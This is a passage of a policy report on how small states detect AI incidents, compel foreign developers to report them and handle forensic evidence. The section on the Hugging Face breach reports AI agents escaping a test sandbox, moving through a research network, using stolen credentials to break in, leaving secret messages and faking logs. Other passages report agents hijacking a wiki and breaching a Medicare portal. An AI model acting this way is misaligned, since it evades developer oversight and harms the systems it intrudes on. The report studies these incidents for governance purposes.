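| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise (impersonating a boss or supplier) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware (locking files and demanding payment) | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

These differences probably reflect what victims can see more than which criminals use AI. An investment scam may feature a fake video of a celebrity, whereas an AI-written email from a supposed supplier just looks well written.

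The FBI thinks the count is too low. Victims linked $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses to AI, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because the figures would look the same if most scammers didn't use AI.

### Incident response teams and network monitoring

A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of security incidents and helps contain them. Its analysts can sometimes find AI in the attacker's tools, for example if malware contains prompts or contacts a model provider while it runs. INTERPOL cites PromptLock, ransomware that uses generative AI to write and adapt its own code. Its African report describes PromptLock as an "emerging strain" in one chapter and a concept from academia in another. PromptLock is therefore evidence that such malware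 is possible, but not that criminals in Africa are using it.

If the attacker keeps the model on a separate machine, the victim's network will contain no such clue. Analysts also have little reason to look for one when their job is to fix the vulnerability and restore the service. Services Australia's staff approached OpenAI's email in this way.

Network monitoring is also difficult because there are so many attempted attacks. Kenya's Communications Authority reported hundreds of millions of intrusion attempts between July and September 2025. A security company that shares data with INTERPOL blocked more than 6.5 billion threats in Asia and the South Pacific in 2024. INTERPOL divides these into threats that arrived by email, in files and over the web. These categories are useful for defenders, but they do not show whether a model wrote the attack.

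Even if a CERT recognises that AI was involved, the police may not hear about it. INTERPOL found that the lack of standard procedures between police and cybersecurity agencies in Africa makes it harder for them to work together. It rates collaboration as weakest in Central Africa.

### Banks and telecoms companies

Banks and phone companies can see the money and phone numbers that most fraud depends on. They can also detect AI use when someone opens an account, because criminals use AI to build synthetic identities that combine real personal data with invented details. The clue might be a manipulated face in an identity check, or nearly the same face on many applications. INTERPOL cites a figure from Smile ID, an identity-verification company, showing a sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents across Africa between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. Smile ID has a commercial interest in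 the figure because it sells protection against such fraud, but it also handles identity checks that the police never see. If a synthetic identity passes every check, the resulting account looks normal.

Much of what these companies notice does not reach investigators in time. INTERPOL (2026), announcing the African report, called the lack of real-time data sharing between banks, telecoms companies and police a "dangerous blind spot". According to the report, banks could detect suspicious transactions but often needed a court order to freeze an account, and getting one could take weeks or months. Telecoms companies often required a court order before sharing records of SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number.

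Faster cooperation would save money without necessarily revealing whether AI was involved. In 2025 the FBI's team for recovering stolen funds worked with banks on 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, 58% of what criminals had tried to steal. Stopping a transfer doesn't require knowing whether a voice was synthetic, so a bank has little reason to record that detail.

### Journalists and incident databases

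Sometimes the first person to recognise a deepfake is the person it imitates. INTERPOL describes a deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan that promoted a fraudulent investment scheme and cost victims more than US$2 million before the authorities intervened. INTERPOL's source is a news report that Sudhir Ruparelia, the businessman whose image the scammers had used, had warned the public. A warning like this can reach the authorities through the press before any victim complains, but only if the scammers imitate someone whom reporters will quote.

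Journalists can also connect events that look minor in isolation. Gomez and colleagues cite a cluster of influence campaigns that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles and were funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and media auditors identified the cluster. Gomez and colleagues conclude that AI developers would have missed it even if they had shared all their data with each other.

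Governments could copy some of this work cheaply. The media-monitoring company NewsGuard audited ten major chatbots and found that they repeated claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites 33% of the time. Anyone with access to public chatbots can run such a test, and a government could do so in languages that foreign auditors neglect.

Incident databases collect cases that someone else has already found. The best known, the AI Incident Database, includes alleged harms and relies largely on press coverage, so it is likely to miss incidents that companies settle quietly or that only a small local-language newspaper reports. A country with few entries may still have many incidents if few reporters there cover technology.

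Database editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. The GRU campaigns take up four entries, while a single entry covers the sexualised deepfakes that people made with xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images per hour. So counting entries is a poor way to measure harm. The databases are more useful to an investigator who already has a case and wants to know whether the same system has failed elsewhere.

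### INTERPOL's African survey and the 55% figure

The most quoted estimate of AI's role in African cybercrime comes from a survey that INTERPOL, the international police organisation, ran for its African report. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries about 2025, and 36 answered. The response rate was 94% in West Africa, 85% in Southern Africa, 63% in Central Africa and 56% in East Africa. The answers came from police, cybersecurity units and judicial authorities, and INTERPOL compared them with data from private security companies.

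INTERPOL's press release says that AI is "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The report itself says that 55% of cybercrime cases involved AI in some capacity, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". A single case cannot involve AI occasionally, so these percentages may count countries that see AI in their cases, rather than the cases themselves.

The chart that accompanies the claim also supports this reading. Its categories, shown in separate bars for each region, are "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure", which look like the possible answers to a question about how often respondents saw AI. The percentages are consistent with this reading too. Seventeen of 36 countries is 47%, and three of 36 is 8%. Together they make 20 of 36, which would round to 56%, so the 55% probably came from adding the two rounded numbers.

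The figure therefore most likely means that 20 of the 36 responding countries saw AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally, though this is an inference and INTERPOL does not describe it that way. If this reading is right, the survey does not measure what share of African cybercrime involves AI. A police force that saw AI in one case out of fifty could truthfully answer "occasionally", which would be consistent with the FBI's 2%. Each country also presumably counts equally, however many cases it handles.

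The respondents' ability to recognise AI is also in doubt. INTERPOL reports that only 22% of digital forensic units have working knowledge of AI-driven threats and that 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced expertise. These percentages match eight and three countries out of 36, so they may also be shares of countries rather than of units or analysts. Either way, most respondents probably had little help in telling whether a case involved AI. INTERPOL adds that most frontline officers have had no training in recognising AI-generated content, so they may have missed a lot of AI, or sometimes blamed it for fraud that a person had carried out unaided.

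INTERPOL's Asia and South Pacific assessment doesn't establish how many reported crimes involved AI. It covers January 2024 to March 2025 and draws on 18 countries, which INTERPOL did not publicly list (Insurance Journal, 2026). Respondents ranked crimes by the number of reported cases. A category combining misinformation, manipulation and deepfakes came fourth, ahead of business email compromise, but some of the crimes in that category need no AI. INTERPOL also cites a 600% rise between February and June 2024 in discussion of deepfakes on forums and Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian criminals, but this figure doesn't measure how often criminals used deepfakes.

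The Asian and Pacific agencies seem to use more AI than the African ones. Two-thirds said they had adopted AI tools, whereas in Africa 33% reported using AI to detect threats and 31% to support forensics and the analysis of public sources. The questions differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An agency that has AI tools can't necessarily recognise AI in its evidence, although some tools are built for this. South Korea's police, for example, deployed a deepfake detector in response to a surge in sexual deepfakes.

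### Which incidents the rules for escalation miss

After an official notices a possible AI incident, someone has to decide whether it deserves wider attention. Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tested it on ten documented incidents and altered versions of them. At each stage, they asked whether the evidence available at that point would have triggered action.

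The procedure has eight criteria. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. They then check for events that justify immediate escalation, such as a model helping someone with a chemical or biological weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control. They also look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judge the kind and severity of the harm. The remaining criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible harm across borders, and near misses. Assessors classify the incident as "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (countries should share information or offer help) or "discard" (no international response).

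| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| GRU-funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
| Pro-Kremlin websites seeding AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, irreversibility |
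| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |

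The ricin case matters most for governments that have little ability to detect AI's involvement. Indian authorities disrupted the alleged plot, but nobody confirmed that AI had helped, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding the case was reasonable on that evidence. But confirming AI's role takes forensic skill or a developer's records, and a country that lacks both may need international help to get them. Under this procedure, the country could lose that help because it had not yet confirmed AI's role, even though it needed the help to do so.

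Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, that lead to missed incidents:

- **Waiting for harm.** Most triggers require confirmed harm, even where a developer can see a dangerous event but not its consequences.
- **Judging incidents singly.** Each deepfake might seem moderately harmful, while millions of them are a severe incident. EU rules for banks already require them to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause.
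- **Thresholds that are hard to apply.** "Serious harm" to health has no agreed measure that a developer could check. SB 53 has precise thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, but these exclude many moderately serious incidents.
- **Looking for sudden events.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harm on this pattern has no clear start or end.

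For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes, as banks watch for fraud losses above a set tolerance. A health ministry might monitor the number of hospital admission records that mention chatbots, but it would first need doctors to note chatbot use consistently.

The results are tentative. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents is a small sample and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The grouping step, for instance, depended on judgement, because neither the Grok deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. All ten incidents were already public, so the test does not measure how many incidents never become public.

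The paper's finding about who can see the evidence seems more reliable. Before harm occurs, almost only the developer can see the warning signs for most types of incident, while the authorities who could judge the harm cannot see what triggered it. Gomez and colleagues use this to argue for mandatory reporting.

### Cheap improvements

Governments can improve detection somewhat without a developer's help. The simplest step is to ask about AI in crime and accident reports. A useful form would let people answer "yes", "no", "suspected" or "unknown" when asked whether AI was involved, and would ask what the victim saw or heard, which product was involved, and whether a recording exists. In 2025, Burkina Faso launched a national platform for reporting cybercrime, and adding these questions to such a platform should cost very little.

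The answers would show trends in the kinds of AI that victims can notice. If several people named the same app, officials could group their reports and spot a failure that looked trivial in each one. But the FBI's 16 ransomware complaints suggest that such a form would reveal little about attackers' use of AI. It would also miss people who never report. In INTERPOL's African survey, 89% of respondents described underreporting as a pervasive problem, and their reasons included fear for reputations and the lack of any formal way to report.

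A monitored contact point is nearly as cheap. Foreign developers, researchers and other governments need one address where someone will read a warning promptly, know whom to call and have the authority to act. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia's staff found OpenAI's email on 11 September but first contacted the company for details on 22 September. A small state could give the job to its CERT and send the address to the main developers, instead of expecting every ministry to watch its own inbox.

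Such an address helps only if someone outside the country notices the incident and reports it. Both measures could miss a quiet intrusion by an agent running on an open-weight model, because no victim would complain and no developer would know about it.

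## Making foreign AI developers report incidents and cooperate

A government that cannot detect an AI agent's intrusion itself depends on the developer to report it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report certain incidents, but none clearly requires them to tell the government of a harmed country outside the EU and the United States. Other governments can pass their own reporting laws or pressure the company. So far, pressure has worked better for getting companies to change a product than for getting evidence from them.

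### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They report to a national market surveillance authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

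California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover "critical safety incidents" and define them the same way. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would be exempt. The details below come mainly from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian law, and from the New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE Act.

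| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | Set by member states | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
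| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

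The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and request access to models, though The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the EU AI Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has little to apply to until the postponed sections take effect, because they include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

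The Omnibus also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and the recipient of their serious incident reports. If one of OpenAI's own products caused harm in Portugal, the Portuguese authorities might therefore have to learn of it from the AI Office.

"Without undue delay" leaves a lot of room for argument. In May 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Its spokesperson would not say when the company had filed it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. In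 the RubyGems incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

The American deadlines are more precise, but California's starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's will start only when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. OpenAI had recorded the breach of the Medicare portal at least 29 days before it told Australia, so it would have missed both deadlines if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident.

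### Would a harmed third country hear about it?

If an American developer's agent disabled hospital equipment in Ghana and patients were hurt, the developer might well have to report the incident to the California government, but would not normally have to report it to the Ghanaian government. The California requirement could apply because the definition in SB 53, a state law, does not require the injury to happen in California.

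California's officials could then pass the report to the state's legislature, its governor, its agencies or the US federal government. The law does not list foreign governments, so Ghana would depend on the federal government for the news. The RAISE Act is looser. It lets the New York office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion and does not say that these must be American, though nobody has tested how broadly that phrase applies.

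The EU has a clearer legal route for sharing incident reports with other countries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They recommend such an agreement to the United States, but it could be more useful to a country with no developer of its own. A government could negotiate one before it needs it. However, the agreement would only permit the EU to share a report, not require it to, and the AI Office would first have to notice that the report concerned that country.

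In an emergency, the 24-hour rule might lead a developer to contact a foreign government directly. Both American laws require disclosure to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", and neither requires that authority to be American. If patients in Ghana were still in danger, the Ghanaian police would seem to qualify. However, a developer's lawyers could read the rule more narrowly, and it covers only critical safety incidents.

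California and New York must both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a foreign incident response team could presumably file a report too. The state offices may review such reports but don't have to. From 2027, large developers must also give New York the names of contacts who will answer inquiries about the RAISE Act from the state office "or other governmental entities". A small ministry without a contact at a developer could ask New York for one.

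Even a government that obtained a report would learn little from it. The Californian and New York reporting forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Investigators would know there was something to investigate, but they would still need the logs, the model version and the record of what the agent could access.

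### The Hugging Face breach and the definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside, then moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

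This is about as clear a case of a developer losing control of its agents as anyone has documented. Yet it may not have been a critical safety incident, because that term has four meanings in the American laws and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
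- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt, so only the last could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered each part of it and found it uncertain whether it did. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published that evidence in late August. According to Mission Local, their investigation found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer.

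SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing the ability to hack. On this point, Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining requirement is the hardest to meet, because someone would have to show that a break-in with limited financial damage had materially increased the risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. On 10 August, more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge deception or increased risk without the information a report is supposed to give them.

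The EU's definition covers a wider range of harms. Herbosch argued that the AI Act made this breach reportable, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agent incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question is whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Act mostly regulates what companies put on the European market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

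The result would have been the same if the agents had broken into a ministry. None of these definitions makes unauthorised access to someone else's computers reportable on its own, although that is what the victim would most want to know about. Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting on how much an event would teach the government about the risks, and they would include loss of control even where nobody is harmed. OpenAI itself now wants a tougher law in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A government drafting its own law could set a simpler rule that requires a report whenever a developer finds that its system has entered a computer in the country without permission.

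### Reporting laws in states without frontier developers

Several states without frontier AI laboratories already have laws on AI incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to set up systems for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to report to the science ministry on how they have done so. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 also contained a duty to report serious incidents. Australia plans AI legislation for 2027 but has so far agreed only to consider mandatory reporting.

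Such a law is difficult to enforce against a company with no office, staff or bank account in the country. Governments can partly solve this by requiring the company to appoint a local representative. South Korea requires this of large foreign AI companies, Vietnam requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to have a local contact, and the AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative within it. Officials can then serve the representative with a notice and a deadline. But the representative may be a law firm that has never seen the company's logs, and the company may decide not to appoint one. South Korea's maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about US$20,000.

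Laws that let a government stop an AI system are also limited. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified what must be preserved when a system is stopped. A regulator that orders a developer to switch off a faulty agent, without also requiring it to save the agent's state and logs, may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

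### Blocking Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

A country with no leverage over an AI company can still block its residents from using the company's service. In late December 2025, Grok's users found they could upload a photograph of a real person and have the chatbot digitally undress them. Some of the people in the images were children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day.

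Both governments wanted safeguards that would stop Grok from making such images. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to xAI and to X, the social network that hosts Grok, and considered their reply inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced further safety measures. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking.

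xAI did change its product. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* says that the company stopped Grok from making sexualised deepfakes in places where they are illegal, and criticises it for doing the minimum required in each country. For a small state, though, this is fairly encouraging, because a clear law was enough to get the local version changed.

It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed. Just Security reports that at around the same time, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to act, India demanded compliance reports, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The company might have changed Grok without pressure from Indonesia or Malaysia. Indonesia also has more than 280 million people, so it is a poor example of a small market.

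There is no public sign that Indonesia or Malaysia obtained evidence, such as the prompts people typed, the accounts they used, or xAI's internal discussions of the feature. They may never have asked for any, since their demands concerned safeguards. French authorities sought evidence by raiding X's offices in Paris, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve all its internal documents about Grok. These steps were possible because X had an office in France and a law authorized the Commission's order. Indonesia and Malaysia did have one good opportunity to obtain evidence, when the company wanted access restored. A government in that position could require the company to preserve and hand over specified records before lifting the block.

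Critics of blocking say it punishes every user for a few people's abuse, and that those few can often get around it with a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. Both points are fair, and they become more serious as hospitals and small businesses come to depend on AI. A government can reduce the damage by restricting one feature, such as image editing, and by publishing what the company must do to have the restriction lifted. But no block would have helped against the agents that entered the Medicare portal or Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them internally and Australians were not their users. Blocking also does nothing about an open-weight model that a criminal has already downloaded.

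Perez found a similar difference across a much larger set of cases. Two language models classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agents. The incidents are not a random sample and the classification relied on AI, so the exact share is not very informative. But the pattern suggests that giving a regulator new powers will help more with incidents like the Grok case than with runaway agents.

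### Small markets and the other means of pressure

Many officials in small countries doubt that a frontier developer would care about losing their market, and they have reason to, because the developer's home government has much more power over it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. None of the governments discussed here could have obtained a comparable response.

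Large fines could give a government some leverage, but only if it can collect them. A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover is a serious threat from the EU, because a developer would have to give up the whole European market to be safe from it. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, which O'Melveny notes is for each violation, is about what OpenAI said it was spending every two days to search its records for incidents. A small state could copy the EU's percentage, but if the company had no assets in the country and refused to pay, the state would again have to threaten a block.

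Market access gives governments more leverage when they act together. If ten governments adopted the same reporting form and the same trigger, a developer could comply with all of them with about as much work as complying with one, and it would risk losing access to ten markets if it ignored them. Governments can also benefit from copying a foreign law. A developer that already reports to the European Union has the staff and paperwork in place, so it could easily comply with a law that required only a copy of any report concerning the country, and would be embarrassed to refuse.

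Government contracts avoid the problem of jurisdiction, because the company agrees to the terms. A health ministry that buys an AI service can require the company to report incidents within 72 hours, keep logs for a year, and name an engineer who will answer investigators' questions. If the company doesn't comply, the ministry can withhold payment. The contract would also need to cover incidents involving the company's other systems, or it wouldn't apply to an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. This approach suits governments that spend enough on AI for the company to accept unusual terms, and many poorer governments don't spend that much.

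Parliamentary hearings cost little and can produce testimony, but witnesses choose what to bring. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon to Sydney although Australia could hardly have made him come. Even in the US, where OpenAI is based, members of Congress have demanded key records about the Hugging Face breach from the company "to little avail", according to Mission Local. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access, but on its own terms. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. A small country that asked for voluntary cooperation should expect limits at least as tight.

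A criminal inquiry's compulsory powers are strongest where there is something local to search. The raid in Paris may have given French investigators the devices and messages of X's local staff, but records of how xAI trained Grok were probably in the United States. If a developer has no office in a country, opening a criminal case there is useful mainly because it creates a formal basis for asking another state for help.

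### Tumbler Ridge and referral to the police

The reporting laws cover what AI systems do. Developers also learn things about their users, and sometimes have to decide whether to tell the police in another country.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. It had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided that the account did not show the credible and imminent risk of serious harm that its policy required for a referral. After the shooting, it contacted the police and offered information.

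None of the laws above would have changed OpenAI's decision. The ban did not follow a critical safety incident, because no model had escaped, deceived its developer or hurt anyone. Gomez and colleagues similarly left the case out of their escalation procedure because AI did not cause the harm. The decision was OpenAI's alone, and Canadian police could not have asked for the account's records because they did not know the account existed.

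It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Police would have received a report about disturbing messages eight months before the attack and might not have found grounds to act. But they could have compared the report with whatever else they knew about the person, which OpenAI could not do.

Canada obtained changes from OpenAI without a new law. Ministers summoned the company to Ottawa, and it agreed to loosen its criteria for referral and set up a direct contact for Canadian police. Other countries may not get the same response, because Canada is a wealthy ally of the United States and the case was in the news around the world.

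A lower threshold for referral would also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and some people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot or seek no help at all. Letting a chatbot company report users directly to the police could be dangerous in a country that imprisons its critics. A reasonable compromise is to limit referrals to threats to life, have a person review each one, and publish how many the company makes in each country. Companies would still have to decide which police forces to trust, and they would probably know least about those in small states.

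### How much reporting a small agency can handle

A broad duty could also overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Services Australia had trouble with a single email, and a cybercrime unit with fewer than ten staff can't read thousands of notices about chatbots that gave bad advice. A report of a serious incident might sit unread among them.

The number of reports a country would receive depends on which incidents developers must report. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October 2026. Even if every developer had as many to notify, a duty limited to intrusions into computers in the country would bring most small states a handful of notices a year. A duty to report every harmful output would bring far more, and a small agency would do better to receive those as totals every few months. Arnold and Llerena suggest similar periodic reports, using anonymised and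 combined data, for events that don't need a rapid response. For urgent events, they would let the company send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the incident.

Notices about intrusions also raise fewer privacy problems than referrals of users. A developer can report when its agent entered a server and which files it read without revealing anyone's conversations. The privacy risk is greater if the agent copied personal data or if a criminal was directing it through an account. In those cases, the first notice could leave out names and message content, and the company could preserve that information until investigators have a legal order. The agency would also have to protect the notices it receives, because they may describe flaws that other attackers could use and because developers will disclose less after a leak.

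## Digital forensic laboratories and what AI cases ask of them

Investigators can learn where to look from a complaint or a developer's notice, but a court will want evidence that has been properly recovered and examined. Suppose police in a small state suspect a man of cloning a company director's voice to trick a bank clerk into making a transfer. They seize his phone and his laptop, which is still switched on. Both devices must now go through a digital forensics laboratory, and a mistake at any stage could cause the prosecution to fail.

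*Basic Guide for the Management and Procedures of a Digital Forensics Laboratory* (Jones, Völzow and colleagues, 2017), a manual for the Council of Europe, sets out how such a laboratory should work. Jones and colleagues expected the text to stay current only until the end of 2018, and its advice on particular devices has dated, but the basic procedure still applies. INTERPOL's *Global guidelines for digital forensics laboratories* use it as a model. Laboratories vary widely, and Jones and colleagues note that some consist of "one officer with a computer and freely available forensic tools".

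### From seizure to testimony

| Stage | Equipment and licences | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Labels, sealed bags, camera, radio-shielded bags, tools for copying a running computer's memory | Trained first responder, with a specialist on call |
| Copying | Write-blockers or disk duplicators, wiped disks, imaging software, a server with an off-site backup | Imaging technician |
| Analysis | Workstations, at least two forensic programs with yearly licences, separate tools for phones | Computer analyst and phone analyst |
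| Report and testimony | Case management database, portable equipment for showing evidence in court | The analyst who signs the report and a colleague who reviews it |

The laboratory also needs a manager, an administrator who tracks the exhibits, and a locked and air-conditioned store.

**Seizure.** The officer who first picks up the laptop gives it a reference made up of her initials and a number, and everyone who handles it later signs the label. She puts the phone in a shielded bag, because suspects have remotely wiped phones already in police custody. Switching the laptop off could destroy the contents of its memory, which may include encryption keys and unsaved documents, but if it stays on, it will keep altering its own files. She should call a specialist before deciding which to do.

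If the custody record has a gap, the defence can ask who had the laptop in the meantime and what they did to it. Searching beyond what the warrant allows is worse, and Jones and colleagues expect it would almost certainly make the evidence inadmissible. Rich countries also make basic mistakes. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026), quoted in Computer Weekly, says criminal cases in England and Wales are collapsing "often due to missing or damaged evidence". ITV News' *'Reporting the case is my biggest regret'* (2026) reports that the 43 police forces and their contractors do not all store evidence to the same standard.

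The technician connects the laptop's drive to a write-blocker, a device that allows a computer to read the drive but not change it, and copies every bit to a disk she has already wiped. She calculates a hash of the original before copying, and of both the original and the copy afterwards. A hash is a long number that a formula derives from the data, and it changes completely if the data change at all. Jones and colleagues advise using two different formulas, since two different sets of data can occasionally share a hash. The original goes back into the store, and everyone works from the copy.

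A technician who skips the hash cannot later prove that the copy matches the original. A mismatch does not prove tampering, though, because solid-state drives rearrange their own data whenever they have power, even behind a write-blocker, and this often changes their hashes. An examiner who can't explain this to a judge may lose valid evidence.

**Analysis.** The analyst searches the copy for files, messages, logs and deleted material. She should check important findings by hand or with a second program, because forensic software sometimes misreads data, and some countries legally require this check. The costs recur because licences need renewing every year, hardware wears out and analysts need retraining. Free tools can be enough for a whole investigation, but they offer less support and training.

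**Report and testimony.** The examiner may report that somebody used a certain account on a laptop to create a file at a certain time, but should not say that the suspect did it, because a disk rarely shows who was at the keyboard. In court, the defence may bring its own expert to challenge every step. Jones and colleagues also warn that few judges are comfortable with digital evidence and that judges' natural reaction is often to reject it.

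Some laboratories save time by writing a short report first and a full one only if the defendant contests the case. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers in London, lists this practice among the House of Lords committee's concerns. One danger is that a defendant pleads guilty because of a result nobody has tested thoroughly.

Accreditation is meant to reassure the court about the laboratory's methods. To accredit a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, an outside body checks that its methods are valid and its staff are competent. *Digital transformation risk management in forensic science laboratories* warns that results that nobody can verify independently are vulnerable to challenge. Where national law lets an unaccredited laboratory give evidence, its analyst may have to defend the method as well as the finding.

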